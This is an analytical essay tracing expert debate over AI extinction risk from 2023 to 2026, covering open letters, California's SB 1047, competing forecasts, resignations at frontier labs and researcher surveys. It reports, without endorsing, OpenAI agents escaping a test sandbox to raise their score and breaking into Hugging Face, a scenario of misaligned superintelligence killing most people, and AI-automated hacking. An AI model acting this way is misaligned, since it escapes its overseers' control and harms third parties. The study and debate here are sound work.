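LeCun told the BBC in June that fears of an existential threat were "preposterously ridiculous", and that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines" (quoted in Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he also compared such fears to an "apocalyptic cult". He had made the same point about human nature in 2019, and Russell's example of the coffee robot remains a good answer to it.

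LeCun also repeated his 2019 complaint that the debate was premature. In response to the extinction statement, he wrote that somebody would first need a basic design for even "dog-level" AI. Engineers do need some knowledge of a system before they can make it safe, but this is an argument about when to start safety work, and it weakens as AI becomes more capable. It also assumes there will be enough time between the first workable design and the first dangerous system, which Bengio and Hinton doubted.

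Ng called the proposed pause "ill-advised" and saw its coverage as a warning that "doomsayers" were telling their story better than optimists (Ng, 2023, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*). He thought that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would be terrible policy. In another letter to readers that year, he compared the fear of AI to earlier panics about novels, lifts and cars, although he admitted that prominent scientists supported this one.

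That support seems to have bothered Ng enough to investigate. In June he met Hinton, and the two then said publicly that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on risk, as climate scientists had on warming. They also agreed that language models understand the world to some extent. Ng's view of what the models could do was therefore much closer to Hinton's than to Emily Bender's, but he did not share Hinton's alarm. By late October he was arguing that talk of extinction was itself harmful because it scared young people away from the field (Ng, 2023, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*). In an interview that week, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he called the threat vastly exaggerated.

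Blake Richards and three colleagues made a more detailed case for calm in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema. Richards and two of his co-authors worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The four argued that a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which was a long way off and would take many separate human decisions to build, and people could stop at any of those decisions.

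Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that checkpoints would be of little use once superintelligence exists, since by definition such a system would be better than people at planning, persuasion and making money. This reply relies a bit too much on a definition, which is what Brooks complained about when he said people imagine future AI as magic. A highly persuasive system would still need somebody to run the chip factories.

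Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the earlier checkpoints. They point out that the pause letter can be read as a proposal to use one. People could stop at a checkpoint, but they might not, and in 2023 several of the companies involved were telling the public that they were in a race.

### Kyunghyun Cho and the "hero scientists"

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whose work on machine translation helped lead to the technology behind ChatGPT, objected that people were giving too much weight to two or three researchers. He had worked under Bengio and said he had immense respect for him and Hinton. But in an interview with VentureBeat he complained that the press was reviving the idea of the "hero scientist", when thousands of people had developed machine learning over decades. He thought it was deliberate that organisers always put Hinton and Bengio at the top of their letters.

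Cho also had a technical reason. Judging AI risk means estimating how likely each possible future is and deciding how good or bad it would be, and he said that both involve subjective choices. Expertise in training neural networks does not settle either one. He applied this to himself and avoided sharing his own view of the risk because, he said, "my authority is not well-calibrated", and he had never signed a petition.

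This is a sound warning about how to read the news of 2023, and the Reuters Institute's finding that a dozen people received most of the press mentions supports it. But it cannot show that Hinton and Bengio were wrong, and it applies equally to LeCun, whom reporters were just as eager to quote. Cho went too far in agreeing with Sara Hooker, who ran the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, that the people warning of danger were a fringe group in machine learning. The 2023 ESPAI results suggest that researchers who think the danger is real are not a fringe, though those who want to halt development may be.

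If careful researchers like him decline to give their opinions because they are only individuals, reporters will keep calling less careful ones.

In July, more than 1,300 people responded to the earlier letters by signing one from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. The letter called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Its signatories wanted professional standards, international collaboration and strong regulation (Fortune, 2023). They were more than three times as numerous as the extinction statement's initial signatories, but the Center for AI Safety had been more selective about whom it asked, and neither count is much evidence of what the field as a whole thought.

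### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

The pause letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, therefore had a particular reason to dislike the letter. Mitchell said that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous.

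Tegmark replied that citing a work means claiming its support only for the sentence that cites it, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. FLI also demanded watermarking and liability, which would apply to existing products. But its main demand would have done nothing about a biased hiring program or a wrongful arrest.

Alex Hanna and Bender made the same objection to the extinction statement in their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed false arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography and the traumatic work of labelling violent material, and accused companies of using imaginary dangers to misdirect regulators. They also wrote that language models cannot reason, a claim that is much harder to defend now. But their argument about distraction does not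 depend on that claim, because the public could be paying too much attention to extinction even if the danger is real. Aidan Gomez, who ran Cohere and believed in language models, called constant debate about extinction "an absurd use of our time" and worried instead about large numbers of fake social media accounts (Fortune, 2023).

Whether focusing on a possible catastrophe is a distraction depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues identify this likelihood as one of the main disagreements between the two sides. People concerned with alignment think uncontrollable AI is eventually possible, while those concerned with present harms consider the possibility negligible for the foreseeable future. If there is a one in ten chance of extinction, spending money to prevent it is hardly a diversion. Researchers can separately test whether attention to extinction reduces attention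 to present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues split the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps. In their version, such talk draws attention from those harms through four effects: it increases investment and hype, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer the public towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every step. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the popularity of ChatGPT explains the rise better than any warning does. Executives also dominate policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries, even though they usually play down the dangers there. And in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

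Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for FLI, which had an obvious interest in the answer. The larger problem is that the paper's examples show that attention to present harms continued, while the critics claimed there would have been more of it without the extinction warnings. The paper also leaves out the simplest form of the critics' argument, which is that front-page space and foundation budgets are limited, so whatever goes to extinction cannot go to discrimination. It does acknowledge that some trade-offs exist.

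*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

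The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts readers from bias and misinformation.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the things that Bender and her colleagues complained about most. Participants read a few headlines rather than months of coverage, and they were members of the public, not legislators, editors or people who award grants. A person can also have more of one kind of concern without having less of another, but parliaments have limited time and research funds have limited money. An experiment that measures concern would therefore not detect even a large loss of funding.

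The Bletchley Park summit is probably the critics' best example from 2023. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) argues that extinction talk risks drawing attention and funding away from the AI that already exists. It cites an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published two days before the summit, in which civil society groups objected to industry's influence and the neglect of the people they represented. The summit's agenda did concentrate on the most advanced models, and the government had set aside £100 million for a task force that came to work on their risks. Whether this was a diversion depends on how the government would otherwise have used the money and the two days. It might have spent them on algorithmic discrimination or on something unrelated to AI.

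## 2024 to 2026: disputes over regulation and calls for a slowdown

The public statements that researchers signed in 2023 committed them to very little. One called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" but set no rules for companies, and another called for a six-month pause that no government enforced. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have put legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Researchers now had to argue for or against specific rules, and much of the debate moved from extinction to liability and open-source software.

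### California's SB 1047

The final version of the bill covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a developer broke the rules and serious harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

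In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed that developers would need no licence, would assess their own risks, and would not automatically be liable for a catastrophe. The four expected severe risks from the next generation of models, and said that sandwich shops faced more rules than the companies building them. Bengio added in Fortune that society should not let companies "grade their own homework". That is an odd argument for a bill that relied on self-assessment, though the audits would have been some check.

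Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet, helped start the deep learning boom, made the most detailed case against the bill. In Fortune, she objected that a developer could be liable for what others did with a modified copy of its model. She argued that companies would stop publishing their models to protect themselves, leaving little to study for universities, which can't afford to train such models. She also criticized the bill for doing nothing about bias or deepfakes.

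Wiener's amendments met some of Li's objections. Developers would have had to shut down only the copies they controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would have become responsible for the result. But people can remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, so Li still had a point about liability. A supporter of the bill could answer that nobody should publish a model that can help someone make a biological weapon if anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards. The dispute about open-source software depended on the older one about how dangerous the next models would be.

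Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker can't guarantee nobody will build the bomb. The analogy suits most uses of AI but is weaker for mass-casualty weapons, because a model that can explain how to make one is dangerous in any product. LeCun, whose employer Meta published its models, predicted disaster for the industry if governments regulated research and development. He also said that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think tanks, so his case depended much more than Li's or Ng's on the danger not being real.

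More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier companies publicly supported the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a small specialised model might do more harm than an expensive general one. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Li had co-led the expert group whose report helped shape the law. She and the supporters of SB 1047 evidently disagreed more about liability than about transparency.

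### Two forecasts from April 2025

People who expected AI to transform the world within a few years wanted different laws from people who expected it to take decades. In April 2025, each side published a long account of its reasons.

"AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, with Scott Alexander and three colleagues. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to do its AI research. By the spring of 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of one agent, which together do the work of 50,000 top programmers at thirty times human speed. Its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because experiments still take time and computing power. Better agents then start choosing the experiments, and by the autumn OpenBrain is making a year's progress every week. In one ending, the company races a Chinese rival, and a misaligned superintelligence kills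 nearly everybody in 2030. In the other, the developers slow down long enough to replace the system with one they can monitor. The writers considered 2027 a plausible year for these advances, though some of them thought a later one more likely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expected AI to have large effects. They mainly argued that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and that the last is slow. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Hospitals bought a sepsis-detection program that had done well in its developer's tests, but it missed two-thirds of the cases. Experiences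 like this make people cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI needs experience of real work to become good at it, so slow adoption would slow the growth of its capabilities too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself, and that people can decide how much authority to give a system, audit it and limit what it can access. They opposed confining powerful models to a few approved companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They preferred to spend on resilience, such as better computer security, which helps no matter who has the model.

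The evidence about factories and hospitals does not fully rebut "AI 2027", because an AI company can use its agents on its own research straight away, without waiting for a hospital to trust them. The question is then whether research inside one company can speed up enormously without much contact with the outside world, and the history of electricity is little guide to that. By 2026 the early part of the scenario looked fairly realistic. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). However, writing code faster does not necessarily mean making discoveries faster, and the scenario's decisive months are still in the future.

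In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote "AI 2027" published a list of their points of agreement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI up to now is a normal technology, and that a very strong form of AGI would not be one if somebody built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether such AI is coming soon.

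### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its "Statement on Superintelligence", which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, signed it, but LeCun and Ng did not. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump.

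This was a considerable step for Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter in March 2023 and that May had thought it naive to expect anybody to stop. The new demand was narrower than the pause letter's, because it would leave companies free to develop AI for medicine or programming as long as they stayed short of superintelligence.

The first condition is hard to apply because the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how scientists could become confident about a system that nobody is allowed to build. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently left the White House, complained that nobody could turn such statements into policy. Supporters could reply that regulators often require companies to prove safety first and work out the tests later. But drug companies can run trials on a few volunteers, and there may be no equally safe way to test a superintelligence.

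### Pacing the Frontier

The next large statement came from inside the companies in July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the incident rattled the industry.

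On 28 July employees of several frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control". They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the world lacks the means to slow down together, so they asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

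The signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange and verify a slowdown if one became necessary, but they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

| Statement | Demand | When AI development would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | At once |
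| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | At once for superintelligence, until both conditions hold |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop the tools for an internationally coordinated slowdown | Only if somebody later decides to use the tools |

The smaller demand attracted people who had avoided earlier letters. Dario Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company. So did Ball, who had since joined OpenAI. He wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

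On the first day, the public list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces an early tally that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In that tally, Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. The percentages are rough, because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and include salespeople and lawyers, so they don't measure what share of the researchers agreed.

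OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so most of these employees were not defying their managers by signing. They therefore needed less courage to sign, but they were not necessarily less sincere. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere.

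Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was still too mild. Its first sentence says that a much better future is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing a bridge with the same words while they disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was below 20% or above 90%. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but approved, because plainer wording would have attracted fewer signatures. After the letter, Kokotajlo became substantially more hopeful that society would choose a safer course.

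Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, published an open letter defending models that anyone can download. They argued, as Li had in 2024, that outsiders need access to models to find their flaws, and that relying on a few closed systems creates its own risks. OpenAI later signed the letter. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a slowdown would be hard to enforce on models that anyone can copy and improve.

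### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private.

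Coxon's accusation was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, but he did not call it fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to. Axios also reported that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

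Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

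These replies confirm that some senior people at Anthropic were very worried. They don't directly confirm that executives say milder things to reporters, and Coxon named nobody. Russell had made a similar claim about senior researchers in 2015, also without names. This time, two people with relevant jobs said under their own names that they were afraid.

Soares, writing as So8res (2026), gives a possible example of softening in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two answers sound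 different, but Soares is a committed critic of Anthropic, and "really badly" covers much more than extinction. Amodei's willingness to give a reporter the 25% figure also suggests he was not hiding his fears.

Some of OpenAI's leaders had also become blunter. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki called a race towards self-improving AI risky (Nolan, 2026). He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, which went further than the letter he had signed in July. OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model on 28 August.

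### Why a familiar number caused alarm

Researchers had been giving figures like Hubinger's, which they nicknamed p(doom), for years. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Yet Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over similar concerns had drawn 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One person can account for several views, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

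Part of the explanation is that people outside the field interpret the number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that a researcher can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears a safety engineer reporting a failure rate. Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's figure comes to about 1% a year, which is several times a forty-year-old American's ordinary risk of dying in a given year. People who had never seen p(doom) used to express uncertainty had good reason to be shocked.

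Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from established physics. They argued that extinction by AI has neither a record of similar cases nor an accepted theory behind it, so any estimate is only somebody's judgement. In their view, a forecaster's good record doesn't make the estimate much more reliable, because someone who gives rare disasters a 1% chance will score almost the same as someone who gives them 0.001%, as long as the disasters don't happen.

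This is a strong objection to treating Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. It doesn't apply to his other statement, that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. There he was describing the state of his own work, and that statement is arguably more informative than the 10% figure.

Lichtenberg also thinks the timing helped, because the public was already angry with AI companies and ready to believe the worst about them. Opposition to data centres had grown over the year, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. He adds that there may have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

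Neither explanation accounts for the milder reaction to "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, in July, when the public was about as hostile and more than a thousand employees signed it. The obvious difference is the wording, since Coxon and Hubinger wrote about AI killing everyone and "Pacing the Frontier" discussed pacing and oversight.

Others saw the episode as advertising, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who does not believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, was angry for another reason. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. He thinks the danger comes from a small class of these programs that companies equip with hacking tools,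 strip of safeguards and leave running unsupervised for days. He wants the companies to stop building them. In 2015, people who doubted superintelligence usually told the public to relax, but Newport wanted Congress to consider acting.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had also organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. The signatories of the new statement say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

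*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an announcement in which the Center made its charges more specific. The Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, of dropping, in February, its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported about 430 signatures by the following evening, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Early signatories included the AI researchers Judea Pearl, Thomas Dietterich and Gary Marcus. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, LeCun and Ng were not on the list at launch. Many of the other signatories were mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers, including Lessig.

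The coalition of signers was unusually broad and included both Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The wording helps explain this, because people who want strict laws can read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint that Anthropic's proposals are too weak, while Verdon's followers can read it as a complaint that the company wants to burden its competitors. Signing therefore shows distrust of Anthropic but reveals little about how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

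An Anthropic spokesperson gave a general defence of the company to Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, an article about Anthropic's wider break with the safety movement. The spokesperson said Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which showing that a careful company can succeed commercially would push others to compete on safety too. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company, responding to Coxon in September, had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

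This defence depends on whether Anthropic's presence makes its competitors more careful or just speeds up the race. Anthropic's support for "Pacing the Frontier" and its call in June for a coordinated way to pause strengthen the defence. But in February it dropped its promise to stop alone, which was the clearest way to show that it put safety before winning. Anthropic could answer that stopping alone would let somebody less careful take the lead, but any of its competitors could make the same argument.

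### Where the best-known sceptics stand

Marcus still considers language models unreliable and sees that as a reason to restrain the companies selling them. Newport reports that in September Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

LeCun has kept his optimism about safety and his low opinion of language models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. He thinks such systems could be safer because they would plan towards a goal within built-in limits. This addresses part of what Russell said in 2019, since the limits would apply to every plan. Designers would still have to choose the right limits. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to automate an attack, LeCun told an alarmed senator that he was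 "being played by people who want regulatory capture". The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss that way, because the company detected it independently. The break-in is also evidence against his view that systems built on language models can't plan, although he can still say that they plan badly.

Ng still expects AGI to take decades. In early 2025 he suggested replacing the phrase "AI safety" with "responsible AI", because he thinks safety depends on how people apply a technology. In January 2026 he proposed a test to deflate claims about AGI. A system would pass if it could do several days of ordinary computer work, set by a judge, as well as a skilled professional. He wanted to stop hype from misleading students about what to study and executives about what to fund. The test would be a good check on advertising, but it would not show how dangerous a system is, since a system could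 fail at office work and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's views are closer to their opponents' than Ng's or LeCun's are. They accept that a sudden jump to strong AGI would be dangerous and want governments to be able to notice one, but they don't expect it soon. Like Ng, they think the people who decide where to use AI have most of the control over it.

The events of July 2026 are a problem for that view. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no hospital, bank or regulator had a chance to refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, which is the kind of resilience they recommend. A rule that covers only applications, as Ng proposed in 2024, would not have applied to the prototype until it was inside another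 company's computers.

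## What surveys of researchers show over the same years

Op-eds, open letters and resignations come only from people who want to be heard. Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) at the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that the researchers who voice concern could be either "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

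The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the best evidence on what researchers thought in this period, because Grace and her colleagues have asked them almost the same questions several times and the answers are anonymous. The timing of the rounds also makes it possible to compare the answers with public messaging. The first round ran in May and June 2016, when well-known researchers were mostly reassuring the public. The second ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the third in October 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

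### Three rounds of one survey

The figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers both later survey rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at two conferences | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
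| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of HLMI (machines better and cheaper at every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

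The dates come from averaged probability curves rather than simple medians. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The team fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For the outcome question, respondents assumed that somebody would eventually build HLMI and assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

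AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey. They do not appear to have come out since, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relies on the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047. The published surveys therefore don't cover researchers' views during the calls for a slowdown in 2025 and 2026.

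### What moved and what did not

The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, while researchers' public messaging went from joking that fear of AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars to warning of extinction. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

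The median can stay at 5% even when many answers change, because people tend to choose round numbers. While it held steady, the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, when newspapers carried many warnings of extinction, researchers' anonymous answers became slightly less pessimistic, if they changed at all.

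Part of that fall may be an artifact of who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 average was too high.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the outcome question to researchers who had published at the two original conferences, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, and people may find a less capable machine less frightening, so the 2% is not proof that opinion dipped and recovered. But the steady 5% comes only from three measurements that used one team's wording.

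Researchers' views did change in other ways between 2016 and 2022. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome halved, and the share who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose by 19 percentage points. Both changes came before ChatGPT's release, and neither went much further the following year.

These results are evidence against the simplest explanation for the new public message, which is that researchers as a whole had come to think AI was more dangerous. If they had, the answers about risk should have been higher in 2023 than in 2016. The results fit better with researchers becoming more willing to speak, reporters changing whom they quote, or a few famous people changing their minds. Changes of mind by Hinton and Bengio would barely affect the survey, since they could account for at most two of the 2,778 responses.

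The exception is timing, on which respondents' views clearly changed. That could have affected what researchers said publicly even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same, because a 5% chance of disaster from a machine expected in 2047 is harder to leave to the next generation than the same chance from one expected in 2060.

These results show little about how individual researchers' views changed, because ESPAI contacts a new set of recent authors each time. In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 people, nearly all the authors it could find from the two conferences. In 2022 it invited half of the authors and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. That implies about 4,300 invitations, so the two conferences had perhaps five times as many authors as in 2016, and at least four in five of them must have been new. Veterans could have become much more worried without changing the table, if calmer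 newcomers held the median down.

Two checks from 2023 make this less likely but don't settle it. Seniority had little effect on answers to the risk question, so newcomers and veterans did not differ much by then. Researchers who published in the newly added venues also answered much like the rest.

### How much the wording matters

In the table, the 2023 survey's date for occupations is 69 years later than its date for tasks. These dates seem contradictory because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation by the same date.

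The gap was there from the start, in 2016. When the team asked for the chance of each event within twenty years, the median answer was 10% for automating all tasks and 0.01% for automating all occupations, a thousandfold difference. Respondents who gave dates gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, but gave the automation of one occupation, AI researcher, an even chance within 50 years (AI Impacts).

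Grace's team does not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Before answering about occupations, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may remind people of obstacles that the phrase "every task" leaves vague. The first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered when employers would replace people, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

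The HLMI date also depends, to a smaller degree, on how the question is framed. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's implied an even chance by 2057. The team gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the overall forecast of 2047 is a compromise between them.

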